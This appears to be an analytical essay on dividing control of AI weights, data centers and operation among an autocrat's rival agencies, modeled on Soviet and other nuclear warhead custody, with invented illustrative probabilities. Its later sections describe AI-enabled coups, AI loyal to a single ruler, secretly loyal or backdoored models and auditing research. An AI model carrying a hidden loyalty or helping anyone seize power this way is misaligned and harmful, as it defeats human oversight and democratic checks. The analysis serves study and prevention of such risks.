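# Dividing control of AI model weights, data centers and operation among an autocrat's rival agencies

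## The proposal and the nuclear arrangement it copies

An authoritarian ruler might divide control of artificial intelligence (AI) among rival state agencies, so that he could use powerful AI systems without any single organization being able to use them against the government. In the simplest version, a security service keeps the model, an infrastructure agency runs the data centers, and the army and selected firms use the model. The idea copies the Soviet Union, which for years kept most of its nuclear warheads under a different organization from the one that would have fired them. The KGB, the secret police, is commonly said to have held the warheads.

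Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this division of AI in an autocracy. Its parts appear separately in histories of nuclear command, research on how rulers protect themselves from their own officers, and engineering work on computers whose owners cannot read what runs on them. Combining these parts is an inference, and the connections between them may not hold even where the evidence for each part is good.

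### Weights, compute and operating authority

The AI systems in question are large neural networks, which process input through a long series of multiplications and additions. What a network does depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, and the program that reads the file is short by comparison and much the same from one model to the next. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through the weights layer by layer, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer takes thousands of these passes, and the weights have to stay in the memory of the chips doing the calculations throughout.

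Compute means those chips, the data centers that house them and the power that runs them. A stored copy of a leading model does nothing by itself, and an ordinary office computer cannot run it at a useful speed. The chips cannot run that model without its weights.

Operating authority is the right to give the model tasks, set its standing instructions and connect it to tools, data and weapons. A model by itself only turns input into output. It can move money or steer a drone only if somebody has connected its output to software that does those things and has given that software the passwords it needs.

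A model needs weights, compute and an operator before it can act on the world. Operating authority differs from the other two because it is only a permission. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and write its instructions without permission. A rule that only the army may give the model tasks restrains the secret police only while they have no chips, and the data-center managers only while they have no readable weights, so the most important barrier is between the weights and the compute.

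The weights custodian holds the model's weights, the compute controller runs the machines, and the operator uses the model. An organization that holds only the encryption key is also a custodian, even if another organization stores the encrypted weights, because the file is unreadable without the key.

### Coup-proofing and counterbalancing

A coup is a seizure of power by people already inside the state, usually armed people or those who command them. Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to make a coup harder, such as promoting the loyal over the able, moving commanders before they build a following, paying officers well and spying on them. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow foreign-policy journal, the ruling party's own bodies and the secret services guarantee political control over the military in authoritarian countries. The Soviet Union used both. From the 1920s,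 special departments, later part of the KGB, watched the armed forces from inside. They monitored soldiers' telephone calls and letters and recruited informers in the ranks, according to *Special Departments in the Armed Forces*, a text on the Federation of American Scientists website with data as of May 1989.

Counterbalancing is the kind of coup-proofing that sets armed or security organizations against one another. The ruler keeps one or more forces outside the army's chain of command, so that plotters in any one force have to contend with the others. Each force needs its own chief who reports separately to the ruler, and it helps if each can reach the ruler without using another's communications network. The KGB, according to FAS, had a strategic communications network independent of the military one. Dividing control of an AI model would apply the same principle to a capability instead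 of to troops. Each agency would hold a piece that is of little use alone, and the ruler would count on their rivalry to keep them from combining the pieces without an order.

### Soviet warheads and the missiles that would carry them

The first Soviet nuclear weapons were stored as components that specialized crews had to assemble. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), those crews belonged to the weapons industry, not the army, for the first decade. Industry stored the weapons in dedicated facilities, assembled them, delivered them, and released them to the military only when necessary. Releasing them would apparently have required a joint decision by the political and military leadership. Podvig, a longtime specialist on Russian nuclear forces, attributes this early central control to the complexity of the first weapons and does not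 cite fear of a coup.

In 1958 custody of the warheads passed to the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense (12th GUMO). Podvig calls it a new structure, but Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007) reports that Stalin founded it in September 1947, with supervising nuclear tests as its first task, so some form of it probably existed before it became custodian. The warheads stayed in their storage sites, but their custodian now answered to the same minister as the rocket troops and the bomber crews. This matters a good deal when using the Soviet case as a model of rivalry.

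In about 1960, an order to use Soviet nuclear weapons would have carried authorization codes. Units would have compared these with codes that the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, had given them in advance. Personnel of the 12th GUMO, which had custody of the warheads, would then have taken them out of storage, moved them to a designated point and attached them to the missiles, or loaded bombs and air-launched weapons onto aircraft. Until then, missile crews stood combat duty with missiles that had no warheads. Soviet bombers did not stand nuclear alert, in the air or on the ground. Before the weapons had built-in electronic locks, preventing unauthorized use depended on keeping the warheads in separate storage and on needing the custodian's cooperation to release them.

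The navy was an exception. From the late 1950s, when nuclear torpedoes and early naval missiles entered service, the ship's crew took custody of a weapon once it was on board, because a submarine at sea could not wait for a delivery from a depot.

Keeping a warhead away from its missile protects against unauthorized launches, misjudged warnings and some accidents, such as a fire in the missile's fuel, but the time and distance involved also slow down a legitimate order. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, discuss this in terms of negative control, which prevents use without authority, and positive control, which ensures use with it. They think the Soviet leadership, which they describe as centralized and over-suspicious, leaned toward negative control and accepted lower readiness than the Americans did.

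The Soviet Union eventually chose readiness over separate custody, at least for its most important missiles. In the second half of the 1960s it began to deploy intercontinental missiles in silos, where they could stay ready to fire. Podvig writes that the warhead units installed the warhead once the missile was in its silo, then transferred custody of the armed system to the missile crew. The order to launch would come from the General Staff over the general military communications system. Warheads were still kept apart from weapons where speed mattered less. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, written just after the failed coup of August 1991, reported that the military could store the warheads of shorter-range tactical weapons separately in secure places, while strategic missiles always carried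 theirs. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) treats the principles for storing and deploying non-strategic weapons as the same across all their delivery systems, and thinks they also apply to the weapons of Russia's Tu-95MS and Tu-160 heavy bombers.

Once warheads were kept on the silo missiles, the barrier moved from the depot into the command network. Soviet designers worked on this slowly and with some care, studying questions such as how many people should take part in a decision. They aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the system they built, the forces physically cannot execute a launch order in peacetime. The national command authority must first issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which does not launch anything but makes it possible to transmit a launch order over a number of channels. Missile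 crews also came to depend on codes from above. De Andreis and Calogero quote a description by Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, in which a crew needs a 12-digit key from the top leadership and gets three tries before the system locks it out.

Podvig writes that the preliminary command was issued through a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff. He considers it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch by himself. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 volume that Podvig edited, adds that the network would accept a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. In a first strike there would be no such signal, so staff at the General Staff's command post would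 have had to generate it by hand, on orders from the supreme commander and the minister of defense together. This let the military leadership stop a supreme commander who decided on his own to strike first. The chapter relies on a handful of reports in the open literature, and details could be wrong. If the outline is right, the division of control constrained the ruler as well as everyone else, which is a drawback in an arrangement that a ruler is supposed to adopt for personal safety.

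### The claim that the KGB held the warheads

If the KGB alone had controlled Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union would be an almost exact model for an AI split in which the secret police hold the weights. FAS cautiously attributes to "Western sources" the claim that the KGB held and transported nuclear charges, which were kept separate from missiles and aircraft, until the late 1960s. The KGB then apparently gave up physical control. Less careful versions of the claim circulated as the Soviet Union broke up. The Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* referred to Soviet military and KGB troops "that now control the weapons".

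Podvig's outline of Soviet nuclear operations does not give the KGB custody of warheads. Custody passes from industry to the 12th GUMO and, for silo missiles, on to the crews. CIA (1963), an American intelligence report relaying unevaluated information up to mid-1961, supports him on the main point. It places the storage and transport of warheads under the Defense Ministry's Chief Artillery Directorate, where a general was responsible for coordinating the security of the storage sites with the KGB. Podvig names a different directorate, but both belong to the same ministry, and the KGB is an outside body in the CIA report.

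Other writers give the KGB a role close to the weapons but not custody of the stored warheads. De Andreis and Calogero say that the KGB used to secure communications for the nuclear forces, while the 12th GUMO's own technical troops kept the warheads that were not on missiles. Kramer describes elite KGB units that protected nuclear installations around 1990, and two sets of codes, one with the national command authority and one with the Defense Ministry, with the KGB as a traditional backup. The Moscow Times reported that the investigator Stepankov went further after August 1991, concluding that the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces. The special departments, whose duties included protecting nuclear secrets, presumably had access to the sites.

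Outsiders could have mistaken all this for custody. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* says the 12th GUMO was "effectively invisible to public view" during the Soviet period, while the KGB was well known. A Western observer who learned that KGB men guarded the gate might reasonably have guessed that the KGB also controlled what was behind it. The earliest years may also have caused confusion, because Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, ran the bomb program. CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* says that purges after his execution in 1953 reduced the state-security presence in the nuclear complex, which became an industrial ministry in June of that year. Until then, the industry that had custody was full of secret policemen. Both explanations are guesses about how the claim of KGB custody arose, and neither disproves it.

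The evidence against the claim also has weaknesses. Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. For the directorate's role he cites its own semi-official history, as does the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, and an institution's history of itself is a poor source on a rival's role. But the evidence for the claim is a sentence about unnamed "Western sources", and the CIA report, which has no stake in the 12th GUMO's reputation, also puts the warheads with the Defense Ministry. A fair reading is that the KGB guarded, watched and listened, but that nobody has documented its custody of the warheads.

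The precedent is therefore narrower than the popular story. The Soviet government kept warheads and launchers in different hands for years and still had a working arsenal. For about a decade they were split between industry and the military, but that period overlaps with the years when the weapons needed expert assembly anyway. After 1958 two branches of the defense ministry held them, so a defense minister who joined a plot would have commanded both. There is no documented period in which a security service independent of the army held the warheads as a check on it.

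A democracy also separated custody of nuclear warheads from the military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes how custody of American warheads passed in stages from a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, to the military between 1945 and 1977. American generals had the same complaint about delay. In the department's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting secretary of defense called for the transfer of all completed weapons to his department because the armed forces needed it for "operational readiness". The United States separated custody to keep a new weapon under civilian control, while the Soviet Union did so partly for technical reasons and partly, if De Andreis and Calogero are right, out of suspicion. An autocrat could copy the arrangement for another purpose, but could not cite the Soviet Union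 as proof that it serves that purpose.

### A reference case

Suppose an autocracy has one leading AI model, and the state controls all the data centers large enough to run it. The security service is the weights custodian and keeps the master copy and the decryption keys. An infrastructure agency is the compute controller, in charge of the chips, the buildings, the power supply and the software that assigns work to machines. The army and a few licensed firms are the operators. Each agency's chief reports directly to the ruler, who can appoint and dismiss the chiefs but personally holds no key, machine or account.

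Two assumptions make the case as favorable to division as possible. The first is that the model's builders hand over everything when training ends and keep no copy. Russia's warhead industry works in roughly this way. According to the Eurasia Daily Monitor, the state nuclear company makes the warheads, gives them to the 12th GUMO and gets them back for dismantling. A file, though, is much easier to copy than a warhead. The second assumption is that the locks work, so the infrastructure agency can run the model without being able to read the weights.

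Each party must act before the model can start. In a normal run, an army staff asks for the model to plan the supply of a border force. The infrastructure agency sets aside machines and starts the approved software on them. The security service checks the request and the machines, then releases a key that decrypts the weights inside the chips' memory. The army staff types its instructions, connects the model to its supply databases, and reads or acts on the answers. When the job ends, the machines wipe the weights from memory.

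Any one of the agencies can stop the system. The security service can refuse the key, the infrastructure agency can deny machines or cut the power, and the army can disconnect its databases and weapons. An agency can block the use of what it holds even if it has no power to use it. After the Soviet breakup, the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had strategic missiles on their soil but no launch keys. De Andreis and Calogero point out that these leaders could still have blocked a launch by parking a truck on top of a silo.

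For a ruler worried about plots, the question is which combinations of agencies could run the model without permission. Under the assumptions above, the answers follow from who holds what:

| Agencies acting together without the ruler | Can they run the model? |
|---|---|
| Security service alone | No. It has the keys but no large data center. |
| Infrastructure agency alone | No. Its disks hold only the locked file. |
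| Army or a firm alone | No. It can misuse a model already running for it, within the limits the others have set. |
| Security service and infrastructure agency | Yes, with instructions of their own, though without the army's weapons and data. |
| Security service and army | Only if troops take a data center and its staff cooperate. |
| Infrastructure agency and army | Not from a standing start. A copy already in memory may go on running. |

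The custodian and the compute controller could therefore run the model by themselves. The operator is the weakest barrier of the three because the others can most easily do without its permission. How much the plotters would lose by leaving out the army depends on what they want the model to do. A model doesn't need to be connected to weapons to monitor telephones, write propaganda or break into computer networks.

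The Soviet history is most useful for the last row of the table. An operator that calls up the model for each task is like the early missile crews, who had to wait for the warhead to arrive. An operator that runs the model continuously for air defense or surveillance is closer to the silo crew, because the custodian released the key long ago and the weights are on someone else's machines. The custodian keeps its veto only if it can cut off a running copy, for instance by making keys expire every few hours. Armies and firms will press for continuous service as soon as they depend on the model, just as silo missiles brought the warheads out of storage.

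## The case for dividing control of AI among rival agencies

A ruler who relies on a powerful AI system wants it to run every time he gives an order and never to run for anyone he has not authorized. Measures that serve one of these goals usually work against the other. Nuclear planners face the same difficulty, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always-never problem. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), a dissertation on newer nuclear powers, quotes Feaver on leaders who want weapons that "will always work when directed" and equal assurance that nobody will use them without authority. Soviet warheads kept in depots were safer from unauthorized use but less ready to fire than those mounted on silo missiles.

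The case for dividing control of AI is that an autocrat should care much more about preventing unauthorized use than about having the system always available. Waiting three hours for the security service to approve a planning job only delays the ruler's work, whereas he may lose his office and his life if the security chief uses the model to plan a coup.

Feaver calls the two leanings assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the hardware close. Under delegative control, commanders in the field are able to use the weapon even if the rules require permission. Britain is an example of delegation. Each new prime minister writes a letter of instructions that the navy keeps in a safe aboard every missile submarine, and the crew can launch without a code from London. An army that kept a readable copy of the weights in its own data center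 could likewise run the model without permission. The three-agency division is an extreme form of assertive control, because the operator starts each job with neither the weights nor the machines.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), argues that every state hands over the ability to use its nuclear weapons at some point, and that states differ in when they do it. Even a state that controls its weapons tightly must eventually do so, because someone in uniform has to fire them. Arceneaux also sorts states by timing. Delegative states hand over the ability in peacetime, conditional states hold it tightly in peacetime but hand it over early in a crisis, and assertive states hand it over late in a crisis.

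A custodian of AI weights also has to release the key before the model can run. But a ruler could keep a tighter hold on a model than on a warhead. Narang points out that even a coded lock only delays someone who has the warhead. Keys that expire every few hours, if they work, would require the operator to get permission repeatedly during a war as well as before it.

### When rulers keep the parts of a weapon apart

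Earlier scholars listed the pressures on a nuclear state's leaders but could not say which would matter more when they conflicted. Arceneaux proposes an answer in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* for nuclear states other than the two Cold War superpowers. He looks at whether a state has a neighbor whose conventional forces could quickly overrun it, and whether the regime faces a serious threat at home, such as a coup, a rebellion or mass protest.

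A state with a stronger neighbor and a secure regime should delegate control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime, because it wants the neighbor to believe that even a small invasion could bring a nuclear response. A state with a stronger neighbor and a shaky regime should choose conditional control. A state with a shaky regime and no such neighbor should choose assertive control. If a state has neither problem, the outcome depends on how much its armed forces run their own affairs. Officers generally want to control the weapons themselves, and they get that control where civilians are used to deferring to the military.

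His reasons for expecting threatened rulers to be assertive apply directly to AI. Tight control keeps a powerful resource away from domestic rivals and protects the arsenal from people who threaten both the regime and the weapons. He also thinks that rulers value the bomb as a symbol of authority, which is less obviously true of a computer model. He counts nine of his ten cases as correct predictions, but ten cases is a very small sample, he was testing his own theory, and governments keep the relevant records secret.

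Some of these states separated their weapons among organizations more thoroughly than the Soviet Union did. Arceneaux and Feaver describe them in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). In apartheid South Africa, the president had to send simultaneous orders to the defense minister and the energy minister. The ministers passed authentication codes down parallel chains that included the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Corporation and the state arms company. Each bomb was stored in two halves, in separate vaults away from the aircraft. In India, at least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, a defense research organization held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Israel's atomic energy commission apparently held the cores in the early years of its program while the army operated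 the means of delivery.

Of the nuclear cases, India's arrangement is the closest match to dividing AI among a custodian, a compute controller and an operator. No coup threatened the Indian government, and Arceneaux attributes the arrangement to a long habit of keeping soldiers out of policy. But a retired Indian admiral, Arun Prakash, told him that politicians feared that access to the weapons would give the military leverage over civilian authority. An autocrat would divide control of AI for the same reason. India is a democracy, though, and neither it nor South Africa seems to have relied on hostility between the organizations that held the parts. They only needed each organization to wait for the leader's order.

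Among autocracies, China offers the best support for dividing control. Its leaders have kept nuclear warheads apart from missiles, and a political commissar at each storage site releases the warheads only when the top party and military leadership directs it. Arceneaux and Feaver note that China kept them apart during a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, when fear of attack should have pushed it to loosen control. They connect the tight control partly to the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. The regime was apparently worried enough about its own people to accept weapons that took longer to launch.

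Pakistan's nuclear arsenal shows a risk of dividing control. Pakistan faces a stronger India and has had four military takeovers, and as the theory predicts, it keeps its warheads in pieces in peacetime and plans to assemble them early in a crisis. The military can probably bypass the locks on them. Narang warns that control of such an arsenal can go from very tight to very loose within days, leaving it with people who have rarely practiced with it. An autocrat who divided control of his AI but feared a stronger foreign rival would feel the same pressure, when war seemed near, to give the army a permanent copy of the model. If Arceneaux is right, dividing control suits a ruler who fears his colleagues and is fairly safe from his neighbors.

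Pakistan's history also shows that keeping a weapon from plotters does not protect a ruler if they can seize power without it. Prime Minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto put the nuclear program under strict political control in 1972 and appointed a close friend to run the atomic energy commission. In 1977 General Zia ul-Haq deposed him in a conventional coup, and the army took over the program along with the government.

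### Exclusive access to powerful AI

Bhutto's generals did not need a nuclear bomb to remove him, and plotters elsewhere would have little use for one because they want to govern the capital, not destroy it. A sufficiently capable AI system, however, would help them in many ways. This is the strongest reason to think a ruler should worry more about who holds the AI than about who holds the warheads.

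*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research nonprofit Forethought, sets out the argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out instructions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design, persuasion and hacking would free its controller from much of that dependence. If only a few people had such a system, they could set millions of copies to work for them, and nobody else would have anything comparable with which to notice or resist them.

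The report describes several ways to turn this advantage into power. The group could hack the drones and robots that the army already uses, disable some and command the rest. It could design and manufacture weapons in secret, without human employees who might raise the alarm. It could also use the AI to stage a conventional coup. In one of the report's scenarios, most military staff consult the same AI adviser, and a few officers with access to the best hacking tools make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The plotters do not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

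All of this is a forecast. The three writers said in April 2025 that it depended on AI far more capable than what then existed, and no past coup of this kind supports it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats the claim that whoever controls a superintelligent system could carry out a "snap coup" against any political or military authority, but it cites the Forethought report, so it is more an endorsement than separate evidence. A weaker version of the argument would still matter to a ruler. A security service with sole control of an AI very good at planning and hacking would be more dangerous to him than one without, even if it still needed human soldiers.

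To counter exclusive access, Forethought proposes spreading access and authority. It recommends that several officials have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and that different teams handle different stages of building a model. It also recommends that developers compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it in several places. These measures would fit the three-agency division. For example, the security service, the infrastructure agency and the army could each keep the fingerprint and check that the model the machines load is the one the ruler approved.

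Forethought's purpose is nearly the opposite of an autocrat's. It counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and it wrote its remedies for democracies. They include access for legislators from all the major parties, independent auditors, published rules of behavior, and AI systems that refuse illegal orders from anyone. Forethought thinks its account of the danger also covers autocracies and that many of its principles apply more widely. An autocrat could accept that account and keep only the remedies that restrain his subordinates. Forethought also hopes leaders will support safeguards because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, but a sitting autocrat knows he already has it.

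Dividing control also differs from what Forethought mostly wants, which is for several parties to have working AI so that they can watch and resist one another. Under the division, each agency holds a part that does not work alone, so an agency that turns against the ruler cannot use the AI until it finds a partner. If every agency had working AI, a rebellious one would have a powerful tool from the start, though its opponents would be equally powerful. An autocrat would probably prefer the division, since three fully equipped agencies are three possible sources of a coup.

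Forethought also advises against a single national AI project, because nobody outside it could check its work, and a flaw or hidden allegiance in its model would spread to everyone who used it. The reference case has this weakness because it relies on a single leading model, however carefully the ruler divides custody afterward.

### The arithmetic of three agencies

No data exist on how often agencies would conspire to misuse an AI model. The numbers below are invented to show how the arrangement works and where it fails, and are not estimates for any country.

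Suppose someone starts a plot against the ruler, and each agency has a 10% chance of joining it. If one agency holds the weights, the machines and the right to use them, the plotters get the model 10% of the time. If the plot needs three agencies, and each decides independently, the chance that all three join is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Dividing control therefore appears to make the plotters a hundred times less likely to get the model.

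The protection from dividing control depends mostly on the agencies deciding independently whether to join a plot. But their chiefs live in the same country, read the same reports and may all be losing faith in the same ruler. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10% chance of joining overall, and there is a 5% chance of a shared crisis, such as a lost war, in which each joins with probability 80%. Each agency's rate in normal times must then be about 6.3%, because 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 is 0.10. The chance that all three join is 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³, or about 2.6%. That is about 26 times the 0.1% chance if they decided independently, even though each agency is just as loyal on average, and nearly all of the risk comes from the crisis.

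Adding agencies doesn't help much. Requiring the plotters to get a fourth agency's consent lowers the figure only from 2.6% to about 2%. A ruler would gain more by making the chiefs less likely to turn against him at the same time, though he may not know how to do that.

Even these numbers make the division look more effective than it is, because in the reference case the security service and the infrastructure agency can run the model without the army. The chance that both of them join is 1% if they decide independently and about 3.6% if they face the shared crisis.

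Dividing control also delays some of the ruler's legitimate orders. If each of three agencies independently cooperates promptly 95% of the time, all three do so only 86% of the time (0.95³), so about one order in seven is delayed.

If each agency has a different function, an autocrat cannot run the AI by letting two of them outvote the third. Every ordinary run needs all three, because the infrastructure agency supplies the electricity, the security service holds a key, and no agency can provide what another does.

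A key is different because it is only information. Engineers can split one into three shares so that any two reconstruct it. If three agencies each hold a share, the ruler gets the key when all three cooperate or exactly one fails to, which has a probability of 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99%. Plotters also need only two shares, and they get them with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.8%. The ruler gives up some security for reliability, but he is still better off on both counts than with one agency holding everything.

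The 99% figure covers only the key, and someone still has to run the machines. If the infrastructure agency does that and also holds one of the three shares, running the model requires that agency and at least one of the other two. The ruler can then run the model about 95% of the time, and plotters can do so 1.9% of the time.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Order carried out promptly | Plotters succeed, agencies independent | Plotters succeed, with shared crisis |
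|---|---|---|---|
| One agency holds everything | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Three functions, and the plot needs all three agencies | 86% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Three functions, and the plot needs only keys and machines | 86% | 1% | 3.6% |
| Any two of three key shares, ignoring the machines | 99% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Infrastructure agency plus either of the other two | 95% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The last row is probably the best trade-off in the table. The ruler waits no more often than he would with a single agency and cuts the plotters' chances by half or more. The drawback is that every possible plot must now include the infrastructure agency, which makes it the obvious one for a conspirator to approach first.

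The columns can't be compared directly, because a ruler gives orders every day but rarely faces a plot. If one order in seven is delayed, the delays will irritate him and his generals constantly, long before they notice any benefit. The promptness figures also assume that delays are independent, but a war that cut communications would hold up all three agencies together, probably when the ruler most wanted the model.

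### What has to be true for the division to work

The parts have to stay separate, which was only an assumption in the reference case. If the infrastructure agency secretly keeps a readable copy of the weights, the ruler is unknowingly back in the situation described in the first row of the table.

The agencies also have to avoid colluding, and the ruler has to make collusion unlikely while asking them to work together all day. Their staffs need to know one another, exchange requests and sort out faults, and these contacts could also help them conspire. If he keeps the agencies so hostile that they never speak, more of his own orders will stall.

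Someone has to settle deadlocks between the agencies. The security service may withhold its key because it finds an army request suspicious, and the army may call the refusal the start of a plot. A ruler without a key of his own can only order the chiefs to proceed and dismiss those who won't, which works only if he is well informed, within reach and still obeyed. Narang and Sagan describe a related problem with nuclear programs. Dictators who rule personally, with few checks on them, are more likely than other leaders to start such programs but less likely to finish them, because their bureaucracies are weak. Rulers with the most reason to divide control of AI may likewise have the most trouble finding three competent agencies to share it.

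Deadlock is hardest to resolve when the ruler is ill, missing or dead. India has an alternate chain of command that lets the prime minister's designated successor authorize nuclear use. An autocrat could likewise name a deputy with the power to order the agencies to act, but everyone would then know whom to rally around, and the deputy would have a reason to seize power early. If he names nobody, the keys expire and the model stops until the agencies agree on a new ruler.

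## The case for AI that answers to the leader alone

A ruler divides control among agencies because he depends on people who may betray him, but he still depends on the agencies' chiefs. If AI systems did the work of his soldiers, police and officials and obeyed only him, he would have far fewer people to watch. He could keep the weights, the compute and the operating authority in his own office and stop settling disputes between rival agencies.

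### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought calls an AI workforce singularly loyal when it serves one person or a small group, whatever the law or other institutions require. A ruler has to maintain a general's loyalty with pay, promotion and fear, whereas an AI system's loyalty comes from its training and is the same in every copy.

A robot guard that answered to the leader alone would weaken one of coup plotters' best tools, the claim that the army has already joined them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explains how this works using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most officers don't want to fight their own countrymen and would like to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is with them, which people believe because nobody contradicts it. Even officers who prefer the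 old ruler go along, because each thinks the others have changed sides. Robots that obeyed the ruler whatever the radio announced would not go along, so the plotters would have to destroy them.

AI loyal only to the leader would also help in a crisis that hits all three agencies at once, such as a lost war, because defeat would not change what the AI was trained to do. Such crises accounted for most of the risk in the three-agency calculation. This argument follows from Davidson's account of how coups succeed, though he is trying to prevent such regimes and doesn't offer it as advice.

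A ruler also needs the rest of the country to keep working. Davidson mentions coup leaders in Ghana who handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. Strikes would then lose much of their force.

Forethought sketches how AI in a democracy could become loyal to the leader alone. In one scenario, officials buy robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and the builders train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first, despite resignations and press criticism, and the courts allow it. People object in both scenarios but fail to stop the change. An autocrat would face fewer objections,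 and Forethought notes that a ruler who is already an autocrat could replace government employees with loyal AI to strengthen his hold.

The leader might not have to replace everyone. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10% of the machines were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. By the same logic, a fairly small loyal force might protect a ruler if the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

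Forethought treats all this as a danger because people's refusal to carry out illegal or unethical orders has always limited what leaders can do. Its examples include the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American justice officials resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the many soldiers who have refused to help with coups. A leader with loyal AI could do without such people. He could also discard the allies who had helped him take power, and AI might preserve his rule far into the future. An autocrat would count these dangers to everyone else as benefits, so only practical objections might stop him.

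One practical problem is deciding whether the AI systems should obey the ruler's office or the ruler himself. If they obey whoever holds the office, anyone who seizes it also gets an obedient army, which makes it more worth seizing. If they obey a particular man, they have to recognize him by a code, a voice or a face, over a network that other people maintain. Forethought points out that AI systems will by default have less context than humans and be easier to fool, for instance with false accounts of recent events. A general who receives a strange order can call a friend at the palace to check it, but a plotter who controlled the ruler's communications might only need to send the AI systems orders in his name.

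### The engineers behind the loyal machine

The larger problem is that the ruler cannot make the loyal AI himself. Specialists choose the text it learns from, write the training code, adjust the model to follow instructions (fine-tuning) and test the result. He can't check their work by reading the model file, which holds only numbers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, while a model learns its behavior from data, so tampering with the data may leave nothing in the finished model that a security tool would flag. Instead of depending on thousands of soldiers, the ruler would depend completely on a much smaller group of engineers.

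Those engineers could give the model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly served someone other than its apparent master. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. It thinks an executive at a leading AI project is most likely to create one, but a senior official could do the same if the government controlled development so closely that he was, in effect, the project's chief. Most plausible versions of a leading AI project in an autocracy would be under that much government control.

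One of Forethought's fictional scenarios shows how open loyalty could lead to hidden loyalty. An American president puts a scientist named Reeves in charge of a single national AI project, with very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders those systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. No outside body can detect it, because the project's AI is better than anyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. An autocrat who wanted loyal AI would have to put someone in Reeves's position. If he also let AI do the engineering, he would lose the human staff who might have noticed the hidden loyalty and warned him.

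The takeover could also be less dramatic. A secretly loyal system could help its hidden master fully while performing worse for everyone else, or it could give his opponents bad advice. A ruler who relied on such a system for security analysis might be misled into dismissing his most faithful minister.

Estimates differ on how close this is. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a general political slant, which they think ordinary testing would catch fairly easily, from a backdoor, in which a particular cue triggers harmful behavior. They consider backdoors feasible already. In their most serious category, the model schemes for the person it secretly serves across many situations, without needing a cue. They think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for that, though this may change soon.

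A position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, sounds more alarmed. It reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone may download, and that auditors who can only converse with the model miss them. It also mentions a widely available frontier model that systematically checked one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The two assessments are compatible, since the existing examples are narrower than the feared ones. The frontier model's behavior would matter to a ruler even if nobody had planned it, because his ministers might all be getting their advice from the same source.

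### Looking for a loyalty that someone has hidden

Researchers study detection with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behavior in a model and another team or an automated system tries to find it. In 2024 the "sleeper agents" experiments showed that a planted backdoor could survive standard safety training, so a suspicious owner cannot retrain a model and assume it is clean. Results since then have been mixed.

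The most encouraging result comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, and two were benign. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally audits the company's models had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

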